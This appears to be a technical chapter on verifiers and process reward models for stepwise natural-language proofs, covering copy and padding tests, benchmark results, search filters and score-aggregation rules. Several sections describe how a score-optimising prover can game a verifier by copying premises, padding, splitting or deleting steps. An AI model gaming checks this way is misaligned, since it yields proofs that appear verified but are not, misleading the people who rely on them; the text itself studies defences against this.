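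**Copies and paraphrases.** A high score for a copy is correct, so the result to look for is a copy that scores well above the original. A low score is an error if the verifier is supposed to judge entailment alone, but it is intended if the designer trained the verifier to reject copies. If such a verifier still accepts paraphrases, it has probably learned to spot repeated strings, and a prover can get past it by rewording. If a verifier accepts both but scores paraphrases much lower, it may be relying on overlap, because both conclusions follow equally well.

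Dropping a conjunct from a conclusion, or wording it more vaguely, makes it claim less than the premises allow. If these weaker conclusions regularly outscore the originals, a system that ranks steps by score will tend to prefer over-cautious proofs, and a stricter threshold will make this tendency worse.

Any premises entail a tautology under the classical definition of entailment, but "neutral" is also a defensible label under the definition used in textual entailment recognition tasks. The tester should choose a label beforehand and check how consistently the verifier assigns it. If the verifier accepts tautologies, the prover can add any number of them as passing steps.

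Adding a tautology to the original conclusion can also reveal whether a verifier relies on word overlap. In 2018, Aakanksha Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs, which lowers the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise but leaves the correct label unchanged. If the same phrase makes a verifier's score drop sharply, that suggests the verifier is sensitive to overlap, although the odd wording could account for some of the drop.

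A verifier that receives one step at a time should give a repeated step the same score both times, so repeating a step is an informative test only if the verifier also receives the earlier steps. If it does and the score doesn't fall, the verifier isn't using those steps to detect repetition.

An invalid control reuses the premises' words in a sentence that doesn't follow from them, as the invalid half of HANS does. A verifier should accept almost none of these controls. Accepting both copies and controls at high rates is the clearest sign that it relies on word overlap.

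For a backward prover, the tester keeps the hypothesis and replaces one premise with the hypothesis itself, a paraphrase of it, or the hypothesis joined to another claim.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. A verifier scores five original steps, along with a copy and an invalid control made from each.

| Step | Original | Copy | Invalid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
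| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Mean score | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Accepted at a threshold of 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Accepted at a threshold of 0.9 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts 80% of the originals and 100% of the copies. The scores show a bigger problem, because every copy outscores its original, by 0.24 on average. A prover that always chose the highest-scoring step would therefore always copy. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the invalid controls, but it would also reject four of the five good steps and still accept every copy. In step 4, the verifier scored the invalid control above the good conclusion, which suggests that overlap is part of the cause. A test would need many more steps to support any of these conclusions.

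### Padded steps in mathematical solutions

The best published measurements of padding come from mathematics. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, and developers often use its scores as a reward when they train a prover. Its task differs from entailment in two ways. It usually receives the problem and all the steps so far instead of a short list of premises, so it could in principle detect that a step repeats an earlier one. It also judges whether a step is correct within the whole solution, whereas entailment concerns whether one sentence follows from others.

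*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of flawed step these models catch, using 6,216 cases. GPT-4o made each case by inserting a particular kind of flaw into a correct solution from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with a label on every step. In 758 redundancy cases, it added steps that a reader could delete without affecting the solution. In 758 circularity cases, the reasoning had to loop back to an earlier step. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the benchmark and judged over 92% of the changes correct.

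One redundancy case concerns the price of gelato in lire and dollars. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000. The padded version rechecks the division and then the multiplication, and the benchmark counts both checks as flaws. Nie and colleagues treated repeated checks just as strictly in their labels. In a circularity case about an algebraic expression, the solution assumes that the answer is 2, substitutes it into the equation, and treats the assumption as verified. This is closer to assuming what is to be proved than to a harmless loop, so the circularity category mixes faults of different severity.

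An entailment verifier is right to accept the repeated division, but PRMBench counts this as a mistake. A low score on these categories therefore shows that the model's step scores won't filter out padding, not that the model is bad at judging entailment.

For each step, the benchmark takes the model's scores for correctness and redundancy, applies the model's threshold, and records whether the model accepts the step. It then combines two numbers:

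PRMScore = w₁ × F1neg + w₂ × F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the good steps, and F1neg is the same measure for the flawed ones. The published scores are consistent with weighting the two equally. For example, GPT-4o's values of 77.8 and 36.3 in the redundancy category average to its score of 57.0.

These scores should be compared with a baseline, because most steps in each case are good. The average redundancy case has 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are redundant. A scorer that accepted every step would catch no padding, but its F1 of about 93 and F1neg of 0 would average about 46.5. The same calculation gives about 42 for circularity.

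The table compares the two padding categories with the average over four categories of false or inconsistent steps. The last two columns give the share of flawed steps that each model caught.

| Scorer | Redundancy score | Circularity score | False or inconsistent steps, average score | Redundant steps caught | Circular steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 | not reported | not reported |
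| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| o1-mini | 65.6 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 41.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 70.4% | 66.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 | 63.9 | 25.1% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 5.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 57.5 | 1.2% | 9.8% |

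The first four models are general language models that Song and colleagues prompted to criticize each step, and the last four are process reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest average of any model for false or inconsistent steps, and it caught 51% of the steps that contradict established facts. Yet it accepted about 95% of the redundant steps.

GPT-4o caught more redundant steps than any other model in the table, but it also rejected a third of the good steps. Its scores imply that only about one in four of the steps it flagged was redundant, compared with a little under half for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Neither model would work well as an automatic filter without further checks. The human scores are much higher, but they are weak evidence because three volunteers divided the categories among themselves and judged only 50 cases in each.

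Song and colleagues link the weakness to training data. Steps in such data are often labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and many of the neutral steps are redundant. They propose reducing the share of neutral steps in training but did not test whether this helps. ReasonEval-7B, which scores validity and redundancy separately, had the best redundancy score of the four process reward models in the table. It did much worse on circularity, detecting fewer than one in seven flawed steps.

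A scorer that reasons before it judges does only slightly better on redundancy. In *R-PRM*, She, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of each step before answering "yes" or "no", and averaged ten judgments per step. The model scored 52.7 for redundancy and 64.7 for circularity. After further training to prefer analyses that had led to the correct judgment, its average for false or inconsistent steps rose from 66.4 to 71.2, but its redundancy score slipped to 52.2 and its circularity score fell to 58.2.

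Song and colleagues also built cases from biology, chemistry and physics, which are closer to the school science in entailment trees, and the pattern was stronger there. In biology, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 80.6 on false or inconsistent steps but scored 42.8 on redundancy. ReasonEval-7B reached 74.5 on redundancy, which again supports scoring redundancy separately. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer language models may catch more padding.

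A designer can't tell whether a scorer accepts copied or padded steps from how well it picks out correct answers. Song and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each problem, then used each scorer to choose the solution with the highest product of step scores. On two sets of hard mathematics problems, Math-Shepherd-7B chose a correct answer 74.3% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B 73.4%, although their overall PRMBench scores were 47.0 and 65.5. Across seven scorers, the rank correlation between PRMBench score and accuracy in choosing answers was −0.05. A larger comparison of thirteen scorers on four problem sets gave 0.28.

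## Rejecting copies and repeats while a proof is being searched for

If a verifier accepts copies, the designer can still remove them during the search. Most searches keep a pool of statements, combine two or more of them into a new conclusion, and add that conclusion to the pool. A copy that enters the pool uses up a step, and the search may then combine it with everything else. Twenty-five supporting facts make 300 possible pairs, and one accepted copy adds as many as 25 more, all of them repeats. Several of the searches described here stop after 10 to 50 steps, so these wasted steps can keep the prover from reaching the hypothesis.

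Copies on dead branches rarely affect the finished proof, because a forward search ends by tracing back from the hypothesis and keeping only the steps that led to it. The repeats that remain are on that path, and they are usually rewordings that link one step to the next.

### Exact matches

The filter that needs the least computation compares strings. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) presents a forward prover called SCSearch. A trained heuristic ranks pairs of statements, a step model writes a conclusion from the best pair without access to the hypothesis, and an entailment model checks whether that conclusion entails the hypothesis. The program records each conclusion and discards any later one that matches it word for word. The record starts empty in the published pseudocode, so the filter does not catch the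 first conclusion that copies a supporting fact.

A later system, ADGV, closed that gap (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*). Its record of forward conclusions starts with all the supporting facts, and another rule deletes any output that copies an input of the same step.

String comparison takes almost no compute and never removes a useful rewording, but it misses any copy that differs by even one letter. In the soil example, EntailmentWriter's copy began "Plants trees increases" where the premise had "Planting trees increases", so an exact-match filter would have accepted it, even one that ignored case and punctuation.

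A rejected copy also suggests that the premises don't combine. Bostrom and colleagues note that step models tend to fall back on copying in that case, so it makes more sense to drop the pair than to ask for another conclusion. They also tried preferring pairs for which the model was unlikely to repeat the first premise. With 25 facts per question, often mostly distractors, this heuristic reached 0.9% of the hypotheses, compared with 5.3% for exploring pairs in the order they arose and 47.4% for a trained heuristic with access to the hypothesis. A low tendency to copy suggests that two premises combine, but not that the result helps the proof.

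The complete SCSearch system, with extra training data for the step model, reached 52.9% of the hypotheses. Three annotators judged 82% of its steps valid, compared with 65% for a model that wrote the whole tree at once. The paper's comparisons vary the heuristic and the training data but keep the duplicate check, so they don't measure its effect.

### Keeping a conclusion away from its own premises

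A search can also refuse a pair of statements before the step model runs, which saves a model call. ADGV does this with a "consanguinity threshold", η, and refuses any pair whose ancestries share a statement within the last η generations. Sprague and colleagues set η to 1, which they say prevents combining two of the same statement, and higher values did not help.

The later *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2023) describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on combining a conclusion with either of the two premises that produced it. In the armor proof, the prover combines "armor is made of metal" with "metal conducts electricity" and concludes that a suit of armor conducts electricity. Without the ban, it might then combine this conclusion with "metal conducts electricity" and write the valid but useless statement that armor and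 metal both conduct electricity.

In principle, the broader ban doesn't make any conclusion unreachable, because whatever follows from a premise and the new conclusion already follows from the original two premises. Suppose the first premise is "armor is heavy and made of metal". The ban stops the prover from concluding that armor conducts electricity and then combining that with the first premise to get "armor is heavy and conducts electricity". This blocks an over-small step, but the prover can still derive the sentence directly from the original two premises if the step model is good enough to do so in one step.

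Extending the ban to grandparents is riskier. Suppose the facts are that metal touching electrified metal becomes electrified, that a sword is electrified, that a suit of armor touches the sword, and that a helmet touches the armor, all three objects being metal. A prover that combines two statements at a time might proceed as follows:

1. From the rule and the electrified sword, it concludes that metal touching the sword becomes electrified.
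2. From this and the armor's contact with the sword, it concludes that the armor is electrified.
3. From this and the rule again, it concludes that metal touching the armor becomes electrified.

The third step combines the rule with a statement that has the rule as a grandparent, and the proof needs this step to reach the statement about the helmet. A ban on combining a statement with its parents or grandparents would block the proof. This may be why higher thresholds didn't help ADGV, although Sprague and colleagues give no explanation.

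Because the ban works on ancestry, it can't detect when two statements with different parents mean the same thing. Sprague and colleagues report that one of the more common failures in their searches was still proofs that grew deeper by restating the same information in slightly different words. But the rewordings sometimes helped the search recover a missing premise, since both the heuristic and the entailment model favored particular phrasings, which is a good reason not to delete every paraphrase.

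ADGV needs a further rule because it has to supply a missing premise. It works forward from the facts and backward from the hypothesis. A backward step takes a conclusion and one premise and writes the other premise that the inference needs. Only backward steps may use the output of backward steps, because otherwise the prover could guess a premise to fit the hypothesis and then derive the hypothesis from that guess. The most trivial guess is the hypothesis itself. ADGV blocks this if the wording is identical, but Sprague and colleagues say there is no easy way to rule it out in general, because they know of no principle for deciding whether a statement is basic enough to assume.

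The other checks in ADGV are round trips. For a forward step, the backward model must be able to recover each premise from the conclusion and the other premise. Sprague and colleagues designed this as a test of validity, but it should catch copies too. If the conclusion drawn from the two armor premises is just "metal conducts electricity", it doesn't mention armor, so the backward model cannot recover "armor is made of metal". A paraphrase of a premise should fail for the same reason. The test requires two more generations for every candidate step, and it can reject good steps whose premises have several plausible wordings.

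One near-copy still passed the backward checks. Given the premise that a substance is highly reflective, conducts electricity and has a high melting point, and the conclusion that it has a high melting point, the model wrote a "missing" premise saying that the substance is highly reflective and conducts electricity. The given premise already entailed the conclusion, so no other premise was needed. Sprague and colleagues suggest blocking such pairs in future work, which would take one entailment call before each backward step.

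The validators raised the share of valid steps from 40% to 73% across the search, and from 53% to 87% within the top-ranked proofs, on samples of 50 steps each. They also reduced the share of missing premises that the search recovered, from 39% to 14% on EntailmentBank and from 13% to 2% on a new set of proofs about everyday social norms. The drop is slightly smaller than these figures suggest, since people judged 82% of the apparent recoveries to be real with validators, against 68% without. Sprague and colleagues tested the validators as a group, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the rules against copying. The round-trip checks probably account for most of it, because they reject far more than copies.

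### Limits on word overlap

A program could also reject a conclusion that shares too many words with one premise. The table shows the proportion of each conclusion's content words that appear in the premise "metal conducts electricity", first counting only identical words and then also counting words with the same root, such as "conductors" and "conducts". Content words exclude very common words, such as "of" and "through".

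| Conclusion | Identical words | Same root |
|---|---|---|
| metal conducts electricity | 100% | 100% |
| metals are conductors of electricity | 33% | 100% |
| electric current passes through metal | 25% | 50% |
| a suit of armor conducts electricity | 50% | 50% |

No matter where a limit on identical words is set, it cannot reject both paraphrases without also rejecting the useful conclusion in the last row. Comparing word roots instead catches the first paraphrase, but the second still has the same overlap as the useful conclusion.

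Good steps share words with their premises because a shared term often connects them, as "metal" does in the armor proof. The overlap heuristic that Bostrom and colleagues tested therefore rewards premises that have words in common. In *Deductive Additivity*, a search guided only by BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words, proved 43% of EntailmentBank hypotheses, compared with 61% for SCSearch's trained heuristic. A strict limit on overlap would remove many steps of the kind these searches depend on.

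None of these systems uses an overlap limit against copies. Such a limit works best when it is close to 100% and applied to each premise separately. It will catch copies with small edits and conclusions that only drop part of a conjunction. Conclusions that only reorder a premise's words also have 100% overlap, but they are often false, so the verifier should reject most of them anyway.

A success score that includes word overlap can also let a trivial statement pass. ADGV counted a missing premise as recovered if a score combining word overlap and entailment reached 0.7. In one example from a random sample of its output, the missing premise was "Some birds eat nectar" and the full system wrote "birds that eat nectar eat nectar". This tautology scored 0.72, so it counted as recovered.

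### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, and sentences with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match, and equals 1 when they are identical. A paraphrase can therefore have a high cosine with the premise even if the two share few words.

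*Deductive Additivity* tested whether the sum of two premise vectors points toward the vector of their conclusion. The table gives the average cosine on EntailmentBank for two of the embedding models.

| Premises added together | SimCSE | GPT-3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| One correct, one random | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Both random | 0.25 | 0.79 |

With GPT-3 embeddings, even a conclusion and two random premises average 0.79, so a cutoff chosen for one model means little for another.

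Sprague and colleagues used these vectors in a filter that drops a conclusion if its cosine with the summed premises falls below a threshold. The purpose is to remove conclusions that have drifted away from their premises, and the filter will pass most copies. If the two premise vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, then a copy of either premise has this cosine with their sum:

cos(copy, sum) = √((1 + c) / 2)

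For c = 0.5 the result is 0.87, slightly above 0.85, the SimCSE score for the annotators' own conclusions. A filter against copies also needs an upper limit and must compare the conclusion with each premise separately.

That upper limit is hard to set, because general-purpose embeddings measure topic as much as content. "Metal conducts electricity" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity" are about nearly the same thing, but the second is the conclusion the proof is meant to reach. The limit can be chosen using the edited steps from the earlier test, by embedding the good conclusions and the paraphrases and finding a value that rejects almost none of the good conclusions. If too many paraphrases still pass, similarity alone isn't enough. The filter still takes little compute, since the system embeds each statement once and can store the result.

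### A detector trained on redundant reasoning

An embedding model can also learn to distinguish repeating a point from advancing it. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, trained one for a different purpose, to stop language models from reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Across five models, they found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning text came after the model had first reached its final answer. Their evidence comes mainly from mathematics and science questions, where a "step" is a paragraph of free reasoning with no listed premises.

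Min and colleagues fine-tuned a small general embedding model with a contrastive objective, which trains a model to place some pairs of texts close together and others far apart. They trained it to separate steps that make new progress from steps that restate, re-derive or loop over earlier content. They argue that ordinary similarity can't make this distinction, since two steps on the same topic may both advance a solution, while two steps with different wording may repeat the same check.

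The detector computes the cosine between each new step and each of the previous k steps, and flags the new step if the highest value exceeds a threshold. By default, k = 1, so the detector compares a step only with the one just before it, and the threshold is 0.35, chosen on held-out data. This threshold isn't comparable with the cosines above because the fine-tuning changed the scale.

The system, called PUMA, prompts the model for a trial answer at the flagged point and again at the next flagged point. It stops the reasoning only if the two answers agree, the model's confidence in the first exceeds 0.98, and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03 in between. A fallback can end very long reasoning after several redundant steps in a row, but it also requires a minimum confidence.

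PUMA cut the amount of generated text by 26.2% on average. Min and colleagues say that it preserved accuracy, and the average over their five benchmarks supports this. On the two largest question sets, however, PUMA was slightly less accurate than full reasoning for each of three representative models, by 0.2 to 1.0 points on MATH-500 and 0.9 to 2.7 points on OlympiadBench. Gains on two competition sets of only 30 problems each helped to offset these losses.

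A proof search would have to use such a detector differently. The detector should compare each conclusion with its own premises and with every earlier conclusion, because comparing it only with the previous one would miss a premise copied from ten steps back. A false flag in PUMA leads only to an unnecessary short trial answer, whereas a proof search that deletes every flagged step may lose one that the proof needs. It would be safer to move flagged conclusions to the back of the queue, so that the prover returns to them only if better steps run out.

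### NLProofS and its copied examples

NLProofS trains its verifier to reject copies. The proofs in EntailmentBank gave Yang and colleagues many valid steps for training but no invalid ones, so they generated invalid steps automatically. They removed premises from a valid step, or replaced a premise with a similar-looking distractor retrieved by BM25. For EntailmentBank, they also created invalid steps by copying one of the premises as the conclusion. For RuleTaker's template sentences, they negated the conclusion instead.

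The verifier then guides this search:

1. The prover writes one complete proof, always taking its most likely next step. The search stores the statements and steps in a graph.
2. The search samples a partial proof from the graph.
3. The prover proposes several next steps for it, and simple rules discard any that are malformed or cite a statement that the partial proof lacks.
4. The verifier scores each remaining step, and the search averages this score with the prover's likelihood.
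5. The search gives each conclusion a score, as defined below.
6. If the conclusion is new, the search adds it to the graph. If the graph has the same sentence with a lower score, the new step replaces the old one. In all other cases, the search ignores the step.
7. When a round changes nothing, the search returns the best proof of the hypothesis.

A conclusion's score is the minimum of its step score and its premises' scores:

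score(conclusion) = min(step score, scores of its premises)

Supporting facts score 1, because the system takes them as given.

This rule also prevents loops. Suppose the graph contains "current passes through armor" with a score of 0.9, and the search derives "armor conducts electricity" from it with a step score of 0.8, so the new conclusion scores 0.8. The prover then proposes deriving "current passes through armor" from "armor conducts electricity", with a step score of 0.99. The result scores min(0.99, 0.8) = 0.8, and the search ignores the step because the statement already has a score of 0.9. Yang and colleagues prove the general case. Scores can never rise along a path, so a statement derived from its own descendant can at best tie with its earlier score, and the search ignores ties too. Other aggregation rules under which a conclusion can't outscore its premises also prevent loops.

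The guarantee applies only to exact sentences. A rewording such as "Electric current can pass through armor" would be a new node, so the prover could move from one rewording to the next without ever forming a loop.

The same rule makes verbatim copies harmless. A copied fact is already in the graph with a score of 1, which no step can improve on, so the search ignores the copy whatever score the verifier gives it. The copied training examples can therefore make a difference only by changing the scores of near-copies or by leaving more of the prover's proposals for useful steps. The earlier test would show whether a verifier trained on verbatim copies also rejects paraphrases.

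The main experiments, shown in the table, vary the search and the scores but don't isolate the effect of the copied examples. The middle column gives the share of proofs that completely matched the annotators' tree when the supporting facts included distractors.

| Version | Complete matches | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search with both scores | 33.3% | 4.4 |
| Search with the prover's score only | 31.9% | 3.3 |
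| Search with the verifier's score only | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| No search | 31.8% | 2.2 |

Search gained 1.5 points, about the standard deviation across five training runs. Yang and colleagues also tested the system with one part made nearly perfect. Adding the correct next steps to the prover's proposals raised complete matches on the validation questions by 29.2 points. Giving the correct steps top scores from the verifier raised them by only 0.8, since a filter can remove bad steps but can't supply good ones that the prover never proposed.

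In the hand check of 100 steps per system, the gap between EntailmentWriter's 43% and the full system's 77% is too large to be chance. Verifier-guided search added 12 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so its own contribution is less certain. If the annotators followed the paper's table of examples, which lists a copied premise as an invalid step, some of the improvement may also come from fewer copies rather than sounder inferences.

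### TREEWISE and a verifier trained on detailed labels

The RDTE labels are a less artificial way to teach a verifier about copies, since their scoring rules already penalize restated and redundant premises. Weir and colleagues used them for the filter in TREEWISE, a mainly backward prover. A language model proposes sets of two or three premises for a hypothesis, a classifier discards the sets that don't support it, and the search tries to prove the premises in the remaining sets. TREEWISE also takes some forward steps and consolidates branches of the search.

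The search calls the classifier hundreds of times per question, so using GPT-4 as the filter would be too slow. Weir and colleagues instead trained smaller models to imitate GPT-4's RDTE scores, a technique called knowledge distillation. The table shows how well several classifiers matched the human valid-or-invalid labels, scored out of 100.

| Classifier | Science questions | Wikipedia questions |
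|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on GPT-4's scores | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4 with the RDTE rules and examples | 59 | 53 |
| Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model | 48 | 38 |
| Existing small entailment classifier | 45 | 44 |

The small model did better than its teacher, although GPT-4's scores agreed only moderately with the human ones (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.44). Weir and colleagues report that the distilled filter improved both TREEWISE's answers and the quality of its trees, and that the system surpassed earlier tree-building provers on EntailmentBank's questions. The filter combines factuality, relevance, redundancy and sufficiency in one judgment, so these results don't show how much rejecting copies helped.

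### One score for validity and usefulness, or two

Training the verifier to label copies invalid has three advantages. A program can generate the training examples from any collection of proofs, the system needs no additional model, and a search that ranks steps by the verifier's score will no longer put a copy first.

However, a verifier trained to reject copies may give a low score to either a false inference or a harmless repetition. Minimum scoring does not distinguish the two, so a single restatement that scores 0.1 lowers an otherwise strong proof to 0.1. The verifier may also reject a legitimate step because its conclusion nearly repeats a premise, as in the step that unfolds the definition of "conducts electricity".

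Such a verifier may also learn to reject any conclusion whose words all appear in one premise, since this is true of every copied example. It would then reject valid conclusions too, such as one that drops half of a conjunction. McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest this could happen, because BERT stopped accepting some valid inferences after training on data that contained only invalid examples of the same form.

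If a separate check rejects copies and repeats, the verifier's score remains an estimate of validity. The designer can also adjust how much repetition to allow, for example in proofs for children, without retraining anything. Comparing strings and ancestry takes almost no compute, but a two-way entailment test needs two calls for each premise, or 40 for ten candidate steps with two premises each. Running the string and ancestry comparisons first and testing only the steps that the verifier accepts would reduce that number, though the test could still take a lot of compute if the verifier is a large language model. The designer also has to set a second threshold.

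No published comparison among these systems tests both designs with the same prover. The closest evidence is from mathematics, where ReasonEval-7B, which scores validity and redundancy separately, caught redundant steps better than the other process reward models. This suggests that separate scoring helps, but the models also differed in other ways.

For most systems, the separate check is the better default. The exception is a forward prover that has a fixed list of facts and uses the verifier only to rank candidate steps. Wrongly rejecting a restatement usually does little harm there, because the prover can often reach the goal through other steps.

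To avoid the additional calls, a designer could train one classifier with three labels: invalid, valid but repetitive, and valid with something new. The probability of validity is then the sum of the last two, and the copy score is the probability of the middle label, so one call returns both. The copied examples that Yang and colleagues generated would fit the middle label as they are. But string matching already catches verbatim copies, so most examples with that label should be paraphrases and weakened premises. Legitimate rewordings, such as the definition step above, should get the third label.

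## Setting the acceptance threshold and combining step scores

After filtering out copies and repeats, a designer still has to choose a threshold for single steps and a rule for combining step scores across a proof. Some common choices reward padding or overly small steps even if every step score is accurate.

### One weak step and seven copies

Suppose a proof has three steps with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. The table shows how the combined score changes under five aggregation rules if the prover adds seven copied steps, each scoring 0.99, or if it instead deletes a step and the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product.

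| Rule | Original proof | Seven copies added | 0.40 step deleted | One 0.90 step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 9.13 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Padding raises the mean and the sum. Six copies are enough to lift the mean above 0.90, although the weak inference is no stronger. The geometric mean also rises whenever a new step scores above its current value, as a copy nearly always does. The minimum doesn't change. The product falls a little, but only because the verifier gave each copy 0.99 rather than 1.

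The product has the opposite weakness, because it rewards deleting steps. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) shows that deleting a step with score s divides the product by s, so the product rises whether or not the proof needed the step. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single lowest. In Zheng's example, deleting the 0.7 step from a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the product by 43%, from 0.4536 to 0.6480, but raises the geometric mean by 5%.

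Zheng also measured the effect on mathematical solutions, using seven scorers and two problem sets. Each scorer chose the best of 32 solutions to each problem, then chose again after Zheng added a solution with one step missing. The choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. With the Qwen scorer, the gap was small enough to be chance (12 changes against 7 in 397 problems on one set, and 17 against 11 in 302 on the other). Without the added solution, the two rules chose correct answers about equally often.

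An entailment tree gives some protection against deletion because if a prover removes an intermediate conclusion, the step above it loses a premise, and a good verifier should score that step lower. But the scorers in Zheng's test also rescored the shortened solutions, and the product of the step scores still rose after some omissions.

Most comparisons of aggregation rules use ordinary solutions and find small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that using only the last step's score was about as good as the product for choosing the best of eight mathematical solutions. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean was slightly better than the minimum at choosing mathematical solutions, but the researchers adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026) favors the geometric mean for problems with images.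 These tests use solutions that a model wrote without trying to exploit the rule, so they don't show what happens when a prover searches for high scores, which is when padding becomes a problem.

The right rule also depends on what a step score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores that estimate whether a step is correct from scores that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The product or minimum suits scores for correctness, while the last score works better for estimates of eventual success because it already reflects the whole solution. An entailment verifier scores the validity of one step, so its last score doesn't measure the earlier steps, and the product and minimum are the sensible candidates.

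### What length costs

If step scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is valid. The table shows how quickly this product falls as the number of steps grows.

| Steps | Score each step needs for a product of 0.90 | Product if each step scores 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.77 |
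| 10 | 0.9895 | 0.60 |
| 17 | 0.994 | 0.42 |

The longest tree in EntailmentBank has 17 steps. For a proof of that length to reach a product of 0.90, its step scores must average about 0.994. Few verifiers are accurate enough to distinguish 0.994 from 0.98, so requiring a product of 0.90 rules out most long proofs regardless of their quality.

Errors are rarely independent, because steps share premises and a verifier tends to make the same mistake on similar sentences. Without that assumption, accurate scores only limit the probability to a range:

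1 − (sum of the steps' error probabilities) ≤ P(all steps valid) ≤ minimum step score

For the three-step proof above, the range is 0.20 to 0.40, and the product is 0.324. For ten steps that each score 0.99, the range is 0.90 to 0.99, and the product is 0.904. The minimum step score is therefore the most optimistic estimate consistent with the scores, and the product is often close to the most pessimistic one.

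The product can also count the same doubt twice. If a premise with a score of 0.80 supports two branches of a tree, multiplying the scores from both branches counts the premise as 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, although it is a single claim that is either true or false. Including each distinct statement and step only once in the product avoids this.

### Fewer steps or smaller ones

A prover rewarded for high scores can change its step size to suit the way step scores are combined. If the scores are multiplied, merging two steps raises the proof's score when the merged step scores higher than the product of the original two. If the minimum is used, splitting a step can raise the proof's score when both parts score higher than the original.

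Suppose the verifier gives 0.82 to the inference that a suit of armor conducts electricity. The prover splits it into two steps, first concluding that armor is made of a conducting material and then that it conducts electricity. If each step scores 0.90, the minimum of the step scores rises from 0.82 to 0.90, while their product falls to 0.81. A per-step threshold of 0.85 rejects the original inference but accepts both smaller steps, so a strict threshold encourages splitting even if the aggregation rule doesn't.

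Splitting a step helps the verifier if it exposes an assumption that the original step hid, as the two-step armor proof does. A designer can test whether splitting makes checking more accurate by splitting invalid inferences as well as valid ones. Splitting has helped if the gap between the scores of valid and invalid inferences widens, but if both scores rise by the same amount, it has only made the verifier more lenient.

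Very small pieces can also be harder to assess. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that shortens mathematical solutions by penalizing segments that contribute little. Accuracy on one set of problems was 83.6% with 150-token segments and 86.5% with 350-token segments. On a harder set, 650-token segments also did worse than 350-token ones. The experiment measured each segment's importance, not its validity, so it doesn't show what step size to use for entailment proofs.

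### Small steps that drift from the premises

A chain of small steps can also end in a claim that its first premises don't support. In this example, the scores are invented and each line is supposed to follow from the one above.

| Statement | Step score |
|---|---|
| A suit of armor conducts electricity | given |
| Electricity passes easily through a suit of armor | 0.97 |
| A suit of armor doesn't stop electricity | 0.95 |
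| A suit of armor gives no protection from electricity | 0.92 |
| A person in a suit of armor has no protection from electric shock | 0.94 |

Every step passes a threshold of 0.9, with a minimum score of 0.92 and a product of 0.80. But a complete metal suit can protect its wearer because it tends to carry current around the body, which is why some people who work on live high-voltage lines wear conductive suits. The meaning shifted from "doesn't stop" to "gives no protection" through changes that were each small enough to pass.

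Drift can also happen without any change in wording, because a step may drop information that matters later. "Tweety is a penguin" entails that Tweety is a bird. A reader who knows only that Tweety is a bird might give 0.95 to the claim that Tweety can fly. The product of the two step scores is about 0.95, but the first premise makes the conclusion almost certainly false. This can happen when a conclusion only has to be very likely given the premises in view, but not under classical entailment, where a chain of valid inferences is itself valid.

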